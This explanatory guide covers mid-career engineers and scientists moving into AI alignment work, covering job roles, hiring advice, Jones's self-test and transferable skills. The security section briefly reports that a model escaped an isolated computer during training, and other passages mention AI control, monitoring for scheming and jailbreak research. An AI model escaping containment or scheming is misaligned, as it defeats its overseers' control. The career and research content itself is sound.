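# Guides for mid-career software engineers and scientists switching into AI alignment work

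## What these guides are, who writes them and for whom

Since about 2018, career charities, course providers and staff of AI companies have published advice for people who want to leave their profession, most often software engineering, to work on AI alignment. AI alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is the technical core of AI safety, the wider field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI and also covers evaluation, security and policy. Many of the guides come out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money, and several appeared on its online forum. The field is young and was tiny until recently. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, estimated in *AI safety technical research* that around 300 people worked on technical ways of reducing existential risk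 from AI in 2022.

### The work, the employers and the job titles

Most of the jobs are in empirical work, which means running experiments on existing AI models. A team might run a structured test, called an evaluation, to find out whether a model still refuses a dangerous request when the user rephrases it. The team writes the test cases, runs them, scores the answers, then changes something and repeats the process. Programming takes up much of the day, and a good part of it is maintenance. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs AI safety courses, gives examples such as finding out why an evaluation partly failed overnight and rewriting an experiment that takes days so that it finishes in hours. Other teams work on interpretability, the attempt to explain in human terms why a model does what it does. Theoretical researchers prove theorems and reason about systems that nobody has built yet.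 80,000 Hours reports fewer openings in theoretical work, and the guides for engineers contain little about it.

Most employers that hire for this work fall into four groups. Frontier laboratories such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train the most capable models and have their own safety teams. 80,000 Hours recommends some of these jobs but warns that work at a leading AI company may also do harm by speeding up the technology. Non-profit research groups include Redwood Research, which studies how to keep an AI system from causing damage even if it is unsafe, and METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. Governments have set up institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute, which has an alignment team. Universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and MIT host research groups whose professors also teach and need a doctorate, but these groups sometimes take on engineers too.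 In 2018, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI was offering machine-learning engineers visiting posts of one to two years. Start-ups such as Goodfire, which works on interpretability, don't fit well into any of the four groups.

Job titles are only a rough guide to the work, so a reader comparing vacancies learns more from the description of the tasks. A research scientist mainly chooses the questions and designs the experiments that answer them. A research engineer builds and runs those experiments. A software engineer builds the underlying systems and may never train a model. Adam Gleave, in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, distinguishes the roles by four skills: software engineering, machine-learning implementation (turning a research idea into a working model), research direction, and theory. Research engineers, on his account, have a lot of implementation skill and some software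 engineering skill. Researchers in deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind current AI models, need both implementation and research direction, in proportions that vary. Gleave calls the mapping approximate, and BlueDot likewise tells readers not to anchor on titles, because the split between machine learning and engineering under the same title differs widely between organisations.

### How an experienced reader differs from a student

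Mid-career switchers, people with roughly five or more years of professional work outside alignment, already have a work record. The 2018 guide from 80,000 Hours accepts "comparable experience" in place of a technical degree, and its benchmark is the ability to pass a Google software engineering interview. A working engineer may well have passed a similar interview already.

Mid-career engineers also have more pay to give up than junior ones. 80,000 Hours' *Software engineering* puts US pay at large technology companies in 2022 at $100,000 to $200,000 for junior engineers and around $300,000 to $400,000 for senior ones, a grade people generally reach after five to eight years. Some also have families who depend on that income. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a study published in 2026, draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 organisation leaders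 and recruitment specialists. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, and at least three had given up secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Most of them came to the interviewers through an earlier article on the field's hiring, so the study probably leans towards people who had found the switch hard and wanted to talk about it. It is solid evidence that such people exist, but it doesn't show how typical they are.

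Family and location can narrow the choice. Cameron, whom an adviser interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety*, had spent about ten years in product management for finance when they decided to switch in August 2023, around the time their second daughter was born. They would not leave London and would only take a stable, permanent job, which ruled out fellowships (paid, mentored programmes of a few months) and grant-funded work. About seventeen months later, in January 2025, they started as a research manager at MATS, a large fellowship programme. Cameron blames part of the delay on caution and wishes they had moved faster.

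The remaining difference is that a student can study machine learning as part of a degree. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* notes that a student loan can also support someone who works through ARENA, a self-study curriculum for AI safety engineering, alongside their degree. An employed engineer who last took a linear algebra exam a decade ago has to study in the evenings, or at work if their manager agrees. The 2018 guide suggests asking the manager for a fifth of the working week to learn machine learning.

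### The main guides

The earliest of these guides, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, came out in November 2018, and 80,000 Hours credits it to Catherine Olsson and its own team. Olsson had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience and worked at OpenAI before becoming a research engineer at Google Brain, then Google's main AI research group. The guide accompanied a podcast with her and Daniel Ziegler, who had prepared for about six weeks before OpenAI's safety team hired him. Ziegler had also dropped out of a doctorate, his in machine learning at Stanford, according to the *AI safety researcher career review*. Later guides still cite their route, although two people fresh from unfinished doctorates are imperfect models for a reader with fifteen years in industry.

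Demand for such advice was clear within a year. Ryan Carey, then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute and an occasional coach for 80,000 Hours, was hearing from many software engineers who wanted to quit and apply for safety jobs (*Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*, 2019). The post that most shaped the tone of these guides was *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* by Andy Jones of Anthropic, which the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on *Software engineering* dates to 23 November 2021. Less than three months later, Benjamin Hilton's *Software engineering* (2022) reviewed the whole profession for 80,000 Hours. In November 2022, Ought, the research company behind the AI research assistant Elicit, extended Jones's claim from engineers to anyone who builds software products.

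The later guides cover the reader's circumstances in more detail. *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation*, by the career-advising service Successif, draws on over 400 sessions with more than 200 mid-career and senior people. It is undated, as is BlueDot's guide for software engineers. BlueDot's guide was online by January 2026 and cannot be much older than 2025, since one of its suggested exercises extends METR's 2025 paper on the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. In 2026, Jen B., who had left a product operations job at Google the year before, wrote *A plea to the laid off from an ex Googler* for people Meta had just laid off.

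| Date | Author | Author's employer | Intended reader | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Catherine Olsson with 80,000 Hours | Google Brain; 80,000 Hours | Software engineers, including those in full-time jobs | Some safety jobs need no machine learning; a few months' study may open the rest |
| November 2021 | Andy Jones | Anthropic | Strong software engineers | Apply now if you could make a substantial contribution to a major machine-learning library |
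| February 2022 | Hilton | 80,000 Hours | Software engineers and people considering the profession | Working on a problem directly usually does more good than donating a high salary |
| November 2022 | Ought | Ought | Web developers, product managers, designers, founders | AI safety needs people who build products |
| Undated | Successif | Successif | Mid-career and senior professionals of any background | Build on existing expertise, meet people, and do not hide in study |
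| Undated; online by January 2026 | BlueDot Impact | BlueDot Impact | Software engineers who have finished its technical course | Scale experiments, build research tools or join the research |
| 2026 | Jen B. | Community organiser, Effective Altruism San Francisco | Laid-off technology workers | Add AI safety jobs to an ordinary job search |

Only the last three guides in the table are written for readers who already have a career. Jen B. tells people who have spent five to ten years in technology that they qualify for much of what the field needs. BlueDot Impact's companion piece, the *SWE AI safety project guide*, opens by addressing an experienced software engineer and offers a first project that takes less than a week. Hilton's review, by contrast, also encourages people who have never programmed. None of the guides in the table is specifically for scientists. A physicist or biologist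 has to rely on Successif's general advice or on pieces such as *An outsider's roadmap into AI safety research* (2025). The roadmap mentions physicists, but a data scientist wrote it only a month after deciding to switch.

### What the authors stand to gain

Jones was recruiting engineers for his employer, and his post told them to apply to Anthropic and a handful of similar groups. Ought was also recruiting. The sample projects in its guide are its own, and the guide ends by inviting readers to learn more about the company. Olsson's guide is a milder case, since it listed vacancies at several organisations, including Google AI, which her own team was part of. These interests don't make the advice wrong. People who hire engineers know what the work involves and what a good candidate looks like, so Jones and Ought are better sources on those points than any career adviser. They are worse placed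 to tell a stranger the odds of being hired, because a surplus of applicants takes only some of the employer's reading time, while each rejected applicant loses a good deal more.

80,000 Hours and Successif charge readers nothing for their advice, but both need to show that people change jobs because of them, which gives them a reason to encourage readers to switch. The notes to the 2018 podcast with Olsson and Ziegler ask listeners to report how 80,000 Hours has helped them, and Successif's guide ends by inviting readers to apply to its advising programme. Both also warn readers that the switch is difficult: 80,000 Hours lists stiff competition among the drawbacks of the career, and Successif says it cannot guarantee anyone a job. Jen B. discloses her position most fully. She takes no payment, and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving funds her as a community organiser. She includes herself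 in her list of people who made the switch, with an entry that ends in "TBD".

BlueDot Impact runs the course that its guide recommends. The guide advises graduates to look for openings on BlueDot's Slack workspace and to teach the course while they apply for jobs. In a job advertisement, BlueDot says that it has raised $35 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and aims to place more than 4,000 people in AI safety work by 2027. The engineering guide's author says they work in neither engineering nor AI safety research, and thanks seven people for feedback. Two outside endorsements of the course also come from people with ties to BlueDot or its funder. Jen B. emphasizes the resources that come with a BlueDot course, and Coefficient Giving funds both her work and BlueDot's. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* calls the course a good place to start, and its author teaches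 on the course and once got a job from BlueDot.

The guide writers also rely on one another, and on Jones most of all. Hilton names him first among the people whose comments shaped his review, and repeats Jones's test, contributing to a machine-learning library, almost unchanged. When 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide in February 2022 saying that the need for engineers seemed greater than before, it cited Jones's post as the example. Ought cites him at the start, BlueDot refers its readers to him, and the course handout that reprints Gleave's advice assigns both Jones and Olsson as reading. The guides' agreement that engineers are in short supply is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because much of it traces back to Jones, who worked at a company that was hiring. Hilton also consulted other engineers and experts, so his review adds further testimony. His statement that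 AI safety research was short of software engineers was still on the 80,000 Hours website in October 2025, more than three and a half years after he wrote it.

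## Testing whether existing engineering skills transfer

Jones wrote *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* for people who program very well but have not thought of applying for safety work. He argues that their skills transfer with little retraining and gives them a quick way to test this. 80,000 Hours' review of software engineering reaches much the same conclusion, based partly on his advice. Both date from the winter of 2021–22, so it is useful to compare them with more recent job advertisements.

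### Why Jones thought safety research needed engineers

Jones's argument begins with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2020 and that did surprisingly well at a broad range of tasks. Jones thought it plausible that GPT-3 already had some of the problems people feared in more dangerous future systems, and that solving them in GPT-3 would help to solve them later. He writes that people in AI safety could now run experiments, where before they could only predict what might go wrong.

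Jones estimates that projects involving experiments on large models take hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, most of it custom. Few people in AI safety had learned to work with that much code before 2020, and Anthropic noticed the gap when it recruited. He concludes that a shortage of great engineers held back Anthropic's safety work more than any shortage of researchers or operations staff, and reports that several other safety organisations felt the same.

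The step in Jones's argument from experiments to huge code bases depends most on the employer. A company that trains its own models needs software of that size, but a small team that tests a finished model can manage with far less. An engineer on such a team may spend more time designing the test than working on the system that runs it. Jones was describing industrial laboratories, so his argument is strongest for them.

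Jones expected engineers to doubt that the work would interest them. Many have worked in places where researchers write a prototype and hand it to engineers to clean up. He thinks this picture leads good engineers to apply for research posts instead, where employers judge them on what they do less well. He counters it with anecdotes. The GPT-3 paper lists two engineers as its first two authors. One of Anthropic's purest researchers spent a week rewriting an RPC protocol, the rules by which programs on different machines call each other. The new hire who most excited Jones's colleagues was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

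Later evidence points the same way as these anecdotes, which come from one company and prove little about the rest of the field. According to 80,000 Hours' *Software and tech skills*, last updated in December 2023, many organisations don't clearly distinguish between safety researchers and engineers. In January 2026, Anthropic was inviting both to join its interpretability work, and its advertisement referred them to a post about the engineering challenges involved.

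### What he asked for

Jones names only two hard requirements: being a great software engineer and being easy to get on with. He then lists traits that were common among Anthropic's engineers but optional:

- experience with distributed systems, meaning software that runs across many machines at once
- experience with numerical systems, meaning software whose main job is large amounts of arithmetic
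- caring about AI safety and thinking about it a lot
- being comfortable reading current machine-learning papers
- expertise in security, infrastructure, data, numerics, social science or another speciality that is hard to find

Several of his colleagues had one of these or none. The papers are the only machine-learning experience on the list. Jones's survey of Anthropic's technical staff, then 24 people, fits with this. Twelve had doctorates, nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None had a doctorate in machine learning, although the company had hired two people who did by the time he reported the result. He warned that Anthropic was unusual and that the figures would not generalise well. The company was also very small, but the figures show that one serious employer built its first technical team largely from people with other training.

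Jones's list treats an interest in AI safety as a bonus, which is odd because his post opens by asking for "aligned engineering talent" and half of his test for strangers is about their views on AI. The test is probably a better guide than the list to how much that interest matters.

### The self-test and the objections to it

Earlier advice used Google as the benchmark for engineering skill. The 2018 guide from 80,000 Hours used the company's interview, and Ryan Carey, who called the bar "high, but not insanely so" in 2019, gave the example of someone who had already been a Google engineer for a couple of years. Jones instead asks whether you could, hypothetically, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library with a few weeks' work. He likes this test because it resembles what he and his colleagues do all day. Someone who can get a change accepted into PyTorch,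 a library that many researchers use to build and train models, can probably do the same in Anthropic's own code.

This test is sensible because it uses a task from the job itself, but the standard changes within the post. Jones first asks for a "substantial" pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base), then for a feature or a serious bug fix, and finally tells anyone who could write a pull request to apply. 80,000 Hours repeats the test but doesn't require the bug to be serious. These differences matter to borderline readers because large libraries accept everything from spelling corrections to new numerical methods.

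The second half of the test is "Tell me your thoughts on AI and the future", and passing requires a nuanced, well-thought-out response. 80,000 Hours leaves this half out, so an engineer who reads about the test there could easily think that only coding matters.

Readers raised several objections under the post. One asked what "great" meant and pointed out that engineers can be great in ways that have nothing to do with contributing quickly to a machine-learning library. Jones answered that the description was deliberately too broad. He and several other safety engineers had tried hard to define great software engineering, but found themselves "missing the forest for the trees". They wanted tacit skill, and the test described it better than any list they could write. His answer is honest, but it leaves the more important hard requirement with no definition except the test. A first-rate security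 engineer who has never used a machine-learning library might fail, although security is one of the specialities Jones hoped to find.

Another reader tried to write the list anyway. It included starting and stopping remote machines, resuming crashed jobs, processing large datasets, measuring performance, and choosing between multiple threads, processes or machines. An experienced backend engineer will recognise nearly all of it. But the reader thought the list was incomplete and suspected that the real skills were mostly matters of taste.

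A software engineer with more than five years' experience, average by their own account, asked how to become the kind of engineer Jones wanted. The guide he had recommended for further study seemed to be for people who had never worked as programmers. The closest Jones came to answering was telling a different developer, who knew almost no machine learning, that a few months of full-time study would be enough for someone already familiar with the maths. That study would teach an average engineer some machine learning without making them a better engineer, and Jones told another reader that Anthropic was looking for "very, very good" engineers.

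Another reader asked whether choosing the contribution was part of the test. Proposing a useful feature requires knowing the library and its weak points, which is a separate skill from writing the code. The reader suggested that safety engineers publish one or two difficult practice problems instead. The thread contains no reply from Jones. Engineers can partly avoid the difficulty of choosing by using the public bug lists that large libraries keep, because users have already found the problems.

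The question about AI and the future drew the sharpest criticism. One commenter argued that it would favour people who speak well over people who code well, and that publishing it encouraged applicants to rehearse. Jones replied that engineers were meant to ask themselves the question, and he declined to discuss how Anthropic interviews.

None of these objections shows that the test is wrong, but Jones gives no figures on how many people who passed it were later hired. The test's largest weakness is that it is hypothetical, because people are poor judges of work they have not tried. An engineer with a few weeks of free evenings can remove this weakness by submitting a fix for a reported bug. The maintainers' review then provides free criticism from people who know the code. A rejection is harder to interpret than an acceptance, since maintainers may turn down a good change because it doesn't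 fit their plans. Jones also wrote the test before AI systems could produce such fixes, so a fix that the engineer can explain line by line is better evidence of skill than one that merely works.

### The advice that never came

Jones meant to publish a second post on how to reach the standard, but found it "a much more difficult topic than I expected". In the comments he promised something comprehensive "Soon(TM)". The sequel seems never to have appeared. In April 2024 Jones's website listed the original post but no sequel, and a reader who asked for an update under the post in 2025 got no answer. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, a self-study guide by another writer, covers some of the same ground and is organized into levels like those in role-playing games.

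The missing post would have helped most readers of the first one. Those who pass the test only need to be told to apply, but the best-known argument that engineering skills transfer includes no instructions for those who don't pass.

### The case that a machine-learning background is unnecessary

80,000 Hours had earlier described how to move into machine learning to work on safety. In its software engineering review, it changed its mind and thought it was easier than before to get a safety-related engineering job without explicit machine-learning experience. In 2022 Hilton called the need for a machine-learning background a myth.

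One reason the review gives is that a single experiment on a very large model can cost millions of dollars, so an engineer who makes it slightly more efficient saves a lot of money. Another is that some results could help people build unsafe AI faster, so somebody has to keep them secure. An engineer can learn to do both well in an ordinary technology company. The engineers Hilton consulted suggested specialising in distributed systems, numerical systems or security, all of which are also on Jones's list.

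In *Software and tech skills*, 80,000 Hours calls machine-learning engineering a core skill for contributing to technical safety research. That applies to people who train models and interpret the results, so it doesn't contradict the earlier statement, which is about work people can start without machine learning, such as keeping the cluster running or protecting the data.

The review's advice on personal fit is mainly for beginners. It lists attention to detail and a willingness to teach yourself, break problems into logical parts and try many solutions, and it suggests trying some programming to find out whether you fit. Two other remarks are more useful to an engineer with ten years' experience, who already knows whether they have these traits. 80,000 Hours thinks the best engineers are often people who practise a great deal, so wanting to code in your spare time is a good sign. It also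 warns that five years of experience is not the same as one year repeated five times. The skills page adds signs that a working engineer can check, such as whether colleagues bring them problems to solve, or whether a manager, if required to be honest, would put them in the top 10% of people for the role.

The review's text has hardly changed since 2022. By October 2025 80,000 Hours had replaced "labs" with "companies" and added a pointer to its advice on whether to work at a leading AI company. The pay data still came from early 2022, and GPT-3 was still the example of a successful model. The review describes what 80,000 Hours "now" thinks about machine-learning experience, but that opinion dates from February 2022. In October 2026 the menu of career reviews on the 80,000 Hours website featured technical safety research and AI security but not software engineering. That omission doesn't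 amount to a retraction, but the review isn't a fresh assessment either.

### Which skills transfer

Job advertisements support the central claim, at least for some posts. In or after August 2025, one non-profit safety institute advertised for a senior research engineer. It wanted either an experienced machine-learning engineer or an experienced software engineer who was moving into safety research. Candidates needed general engineering experience and expertise in one of three areas, only one of which was machine learning. The institute's advertisement for less senior research engineers encouraged strong software engineers who were new to the subject to apply. Anthropic's *Machine Learning Systems Engineer, Safeguards Research*, advertised in October 2025, was a post for a systems engineer in the company's alignment research group. These posts come from only two employers, so the sorting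 below is rough.

Experience of running software across many machines transfers directly. A team that trains or tests a large model has to keep many jobs running on a cluster, restart the ones that crash and move large datasets around, and a backend or infrastructure engineer has dealt with most of these problems before. When a reader asked how engineers could be scarce when effective altruism meetups were full of them, Jones blamed low awareness, his own high standards and a mismatch of skills. He said the missing skills were numerical and distributed systems, "not particularly ML". The non-profit institute accepts the same kind of experience in place of machine learning, and mentions Kubernetes, a common tool for managing programs on a cluster. Security work and profiling (finding out which parts of a program are slow) also transfer, for the reasons given in the 80,000 Hours review. Technical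 leadership transfers too, and the institute accepts it in place of machine learning from someone who has designed large systems or led a major rewrite and can plan three to six months of work for a small team.

Other skills become useful once the engineer has learned some machine learning. Debugging is the clearest case. A bug in training code may only make a model learn a little less well, whereas a bug in a web service usually produces an error or a wrong answer that somebody notices. An engineer who doesn't know how training should look will miss the training bug. Experience with A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users, is good preparation for controlled experiments on models, but the engineer still has to learn what to measure. Profiling code that runs on graphics processors also requires some knowledge of machine learning. The institute lists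 PyTorch or a similar library, along with basic linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, as preferable but not essential for its less senior post. 80,000 Hours says the maths matters much less than programming and practical machine learning.

Front-end work, the part of a program that users see, comes up least. 80,000 Hours recommends back-end development and says that the few front-end jobs mostly involve collecting data from people to train and test models. It adds that front-end engineers at large companies often make small tweaks to a mature product, which is poor preparation for a small organisation. Some employers do want front-end skills, as Ought's appeal for people who build products shows. The review also calls functional languages such as Haskell common in safety work, but the institute asks for Python in its job advertisements. Detailed knowledge of one employer's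 internal tools probably transfers worst, although the habits an engineer formed while learning them may still be valuable.

### A worked example

A hypothetical engineer has spent ten years working on the backend of a payments company. She writes Python every day and runs her services on Kubernetes. She once led the rewrite of a large program, and she mentors two junior colleagues. She has never trained a model, and she last did linear algebra at university.

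She begins with the self-test and picks PyTorch. One part of PyTorch loads training data with several processes at once, and a serious bug there might make the processes hang or use up the memory. She has fixed faults like that for years, and a few weeks is long enough to learn the unfamiliar code. Another part calculates gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts a model. A bug there might be a wrong derivative, and she has forgotten the calculus she would need to spot it. Her result therefore depends on which bug she chooses, and she passes because Jones's wording lets her choose the first kind. She has also learned that infrastructure jobs suit her better for now than jobs training models.

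She does badly on the other half of the test. She has read the news about AI but couldn't say which risks worry her most or what an engineer could do about them.

She then compares herself with the team's work as described in the listing for *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, a job Anthropic was advertising in April 2026. She takes the list of requirements from the non-profit institute's listing for its senior post.

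| Advertisement | Line, in paraphrase | What she can offer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work between research and engineering | Ten years of engineering, no research | Half |
| Anthropic | Investigate new methods to protect Claude and its users | Has built defences against payment fraud; knows little about misuse of AI | Half |
| Anthropic | Prototype safer models, usage safeguards and production safety | Could start on the safeguards and production work; needs machine learning for the models | Part |
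| Anthropic | Test ideas by offline analysis | Replays old transactions to test new fraud rules | Yes |
| Anthropic | Test ideas on part of the live traffic | Releases every change to a few customers first | Yes |
| Institute | Significant software engineering experience | Ten years | Yes |
| Institute | Fluent Python | Uses it daily | Yes |
| Institute | Focus on results and motivation by impactful research | Good record of results; nothing yet that shows the motivation | Half |
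| Institute | Experience mentoring engineers or scientists | Two junior colleagues | Yes |
| Institute, option 1 | Substantial experience training transformers, the type of model behind current chatbots; basic maths | None; rusty maths | No |
| Institute, option 2 | Kubernetes or similar, high-performance distributed systems, profiling | All three in some form, but no large-scale numerical work or graphics processors | Mostly |
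| Institute, option 3 | Design of large systems, management of small teams | Led the rewrite and the team that did it | Yes |

She meets the institute's technical requirements through option 3 without any machine learning, as Jones and 80,000 Hours would have predicted. Meeting them doesn't put her ahead of the other applicants. She is further from qualifying for the Anthropic post, because its team also works on the models. In both cases, the gap she can close soonest is her limited knowledge of AI risk, and several weeks of reading and conversation would help more with that than another year of backend work. The PyTorch fix is still worth submitting, since the institute accepts open-source contributions as evidence of engineering experience.

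## Choosing among engineering roles that need no research training

The payments engineer in the worked example can run large systems but has never designed an experiment. She could look for work in scaling experiments, building tools for researchers, running evaluations, information security, product development or management. Employers mix these freely, and on a small team one engineer may both speed up experiments and repair the evaluation software. None of the vacancies below requires a doctorate or publications. Some do require machine learning, but the advertisements often don't make clear how much.

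### An outsider's questions and an answer from DeepMind

After about 15 hours of reading, an experienced full-stack engineer in Japan found that most safety organisations seemed to want machine-learning engineers, infrastructure engineers or general developers, but that hardly anyone in those jobs had described the work. The engineer asked on an online forum what these people do all day, how much theory a newcomer should learn and whether anybody wanted front-end skills.

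A research engineer who had recently joined DeepMind's alignment team, speaking in a personal capacity, said that front-end engineers mostly build chat windows and the screens on which people rate a model's answers. Some research engineers do low-level work, such as making it possible to train and query large models and making the code efficient. Others analyse or train models to test hypotheses about safety. Many jobs fall between the two, and the low-level work seemed to be in especially high demand.

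The reply also qualifies the claim that newcomers need no machine learning. The DeepMind engineer regularly used practical machine-learning knowledge at work, though theory hardly ever came up. DeepMind had expected this practical knowledge and tested it when the engineer applied, but a front-end applicant would probably not face the same test. This is one person's experience of one employer, but it is a good reason to prepare for such a test before applying for a research engineer post at a frontier laboratory. The engineer in Japan started relearning machine learning and signed up for a course.

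### Scaling experiments and infrastructure

BlueDot Impact describes this job as taking an experiment that works on 1,000 examples and running it on millions, or moving it from one graphics processor (GPU) to a cluster. In a typical week, the engineer might turn a researcher's notebook into a program that runs unattended, handle a dataset too large for memory, or build a dashboard that shows which parts of a run have failed.

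BlueDot gives the example of raising GPU use from 30% to 90%. A GPU at 30% is idle most of the time, often because the program gives it too little data at once or loads the next batch too slowly. The engineer measures how long each step takes, groups the data into larger batches and frees memory so that they fit. If the amount of computation stays the same, this cuts a nine-day run to three days.

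To start, the engineer needs solid experience of large systems and the basics of machine learning. BlueDot says that engineers can usually learn the rest by asking researchers good questions, and that nobody in this role has to design a loss function, the formula that measures how wrong a model's answers are. This is mostly right, but the engineer has to know enough to ask. For example, larger batches can change what a model learns during training, although they are harmless when a finished model is only answering questions. An engineer who doesn't know this could spoil the experiment while speeding it up.

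Frontier labs and the larger non-profit research groups do most of this work, although the labs often fill production roles from their own staff. A small group is the better choice for someone who wants to move into research, because an engineer there sees the results of each run and can suggest the next one. Engineers on a cluster team at a large company may never learn what an experiment was for.

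### Tools for researchers

Many safety teams use Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute for putting questions to models and analysing the answers. The institute's *Software Engineer* vacancy, open in June 2026, was for the team that builds Inspect. The engineer might add a feature that lets a model write and run code without endangering the host machine, make a new kind of model available on the institute's own servers, or fix Inspect when an AI company changes its software in the middle of a test. The job requires experience with Python, fast production-quality code, communication and teamwork. Experience with machine-learning operations, such as serving and fine-tuning models, is desired but not required.

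Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is scheming, or appearing to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Its *Backend Software Engineer, Research* post is on a team of four software engineers, whose projects include a tool that searches thousands of evaluation runs for anything interesting and a service that monitors the company's own coding agents for bad behaviour. The only firm requirement is experience writing production-quality Python, and even an interest in AI safety is a bonus. But the requirements are a poor guide to preparing for the three technical interviews, which closely resemble the job. Apollo suggests preparing for them by building evaluations in Inspect.

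Working on interpretability libraries requires more knowledge of how models work. TransformerLens gives researchers ready-made functions for examining activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, so they can run an experiment in minutes that would otherwise take hours of custom coding. NNsight gives them access to models too large to run on their own machines. An engineer who adds a new model to such a library has to know what each of the model's layers computes.

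BlueDot Impact advises engineers to treat researchers as customers. It suggests replicating a paper to learn the workflow, asking researchers what slows them down, and finding out why some avoid the existing tools. This is good advice, because a capable engineer can easily spend months on a framework that nobody adopts. Replicating a paper also gives the engineer a little first research experience. Engineers can start with less effort by fixing a reported problem in Inspect, TransformerLens or ControlArena, which is used to test ways of limiting the damage an untrustworthy AI could do.

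### Running and reproducing evaluations

People who run evaluations spend much of the week checking whether a score is accurate. They set up a model, run a published test on it and compare the score with the one in the paper. If the scores differ, the cause may be the model or the settings. BlueDot mentions settings such as parameters, output formats and chat templates, which determine how a program labels the user's words and the model's.

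Overnight runs that partly fail are another of BlueDot's examples. Suppose a team asks a model 1,000 dangerous questions and counts the harmful answers. By morning, 880 questions have an answer and 120 have failed. An engineer could repair the run like this:

1. Read the logs and sort the failures by cause. Perhaps 90 requests took too long and 30 exceeded the number that the model's provider allows per minute.
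2. Save every answer as soon as it arrives, under its question number, so that a restarted run skips the finished questions.
3. Send fewer requests at once, repeat the failed ones automatically with a longer wait each time, and stop after a fixed number of attempts.
4. Repeat only technical failures. A refusal or a nonsensical answer is a result, and asking again until the model gives a better one would falsify the score.
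5. Print the number of unanswered questions next to the score.

Recovering the missing answers can change the finding. If 44 of the 880 answers were harmful, the team would have reported 5%. But long, detailed answers are more likely to time out, and they may also be more likely to be harmful. If 36 of the missing 120 turn out to be harmful, the correct figure is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. A backend engineer already knows how to write retries, but will be new to checking whether the failures are a random sample.

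Government institutes, Apollo and non-profits such as METR hire for this work. It is also the role closest to research. BlueDot Impact suggests that engineers test whether a safety technique that works on one company's model also works on another's, or take a paper on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and try new prompts. They can then post the results on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers discuss their work. BlueDot says many successful researchers started this way but gives no figures. It thinks designing new training methods, proposing radically new interpretability techniques or leading a research direction requires far more knowledge of machine learning.

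### Information security

In a vacancy that closed in July 2026, the AI Security Institute sought a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* to make it easy for researchers to work safely. The tasks included building ready-made cloud set-ups with secure defaults, signing software so that nobody could alter it unnoticed, and working out how an attacker might get into a new evaluation system. The institute wanted a strong software engineer with an instinct for security, but said applicants need not be career security specialists. Applicants had to pass government security clearance, which normally requires five years' residence in the UK, though the institute would sponsor them through it.

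80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *AI security*, gives almost the opposite advice. It says professional security experience matters most, and newcomers can learn what they need about AI on the job. The advice differs partly because the review covers a wider range of work, including cryptography, hardware and defence against foreign governments, whereas the institute's recruit would spend at least the first year on its own platform, with mentoring. 80,000 Hours warns that many safety organisations have few people with practical security experience, so a newcomer may get little feedback. A general software engineer is therefore better off joining an established security team than becoming the only security person at a small non-profit.

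Frontier companies hire security engineers to stop thieves from copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Governments, think tanks such as RAND and non-profits such as Palisade Research also hire security engineers.

Security engineers have two fairly direct routes into research. One is AI control, Redwood Research's field, which means safeguards against the AI system itself. 80,000 Hours argues that people who break into systems for a living have the right skills for it, and reports that Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from an isolated computer during training. The other route is testing how well models can hack. The AI Security Institute listed example backgrounds for its *Cybersecurity Engineer* job: a penetration tester (someone paid to attack systems and report the weaknesses), an engineer from a security training platform and a vulnerability researcher. Engineers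 may also be able to publish without changing jobs. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's engineering team described how it had used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform.

### Product and front-end work

Ought's 2022 appeal to product builders gives the fullest answer to the question about front-end skills. Ought's engineers were building Elicit, a research assistant, and ICE, a tool that shows how an AI system answers a complicated question by splitting it into smaller ones. The records of this process can be huge and irregular, so a front-end engineer had to show their overall shape while letting the reader open any single step. Other ICE engineers had to record the steps without hindering the people writing the process. Ought said computer science fundamentals would help and machine-learning experience was unnecessary.

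Product managers at Ought decided how much of Elicit's reasoning to show. Showing more steps takes the user longer to read but gives them a chance to notice a mistake. Infrastructure engineers worked on a layer between Elicit and the many models it used. It would switch to another model when one failed, compare two models on real traffic and store each task with its result. Ought hoped to use those records later to train its own cheap models to imitate slow processes with many steps.

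The safety argument is that a system is easier to check and trust when people can follow its decisions. This is plausible, but it depends on users looking at the steps, and each step is still the output of a model that nobody fully understands. Ought also recognised that a team could add popular features and make too little progress on the safety idea. A candidate for any product job in this field should ask how the employer would find out whether the product reduces risk, other than by counting customers.

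The demand has continued since Ought's vacancies. In 2026 Apollo Research wanted a full-stack engineer to build products that monitor AI agents, using Python and React, a common library for web interfaces. It has also advertised for someone with at least five years' professional experience to build an "IDE for evaluations", a workbench for writing and inspecting tests. The workbench job is the better route into research because researchers use the workbench. Both jobs combine front-end and back-end work, so a front-end specialist should learn Python first.

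### Engineering and research management

Research management is the first role listed in 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published in January 2026 after a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS. The role is hard to fill because it requires some familiarity with safety research, people skills and management experience, and because most people who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage it. A good research manager need not be a great researcher, and project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do well. 80,000 Hours says that someone who has managed and expanded a team of 30 or more could help a leading organisation even with little direct experience of AI.

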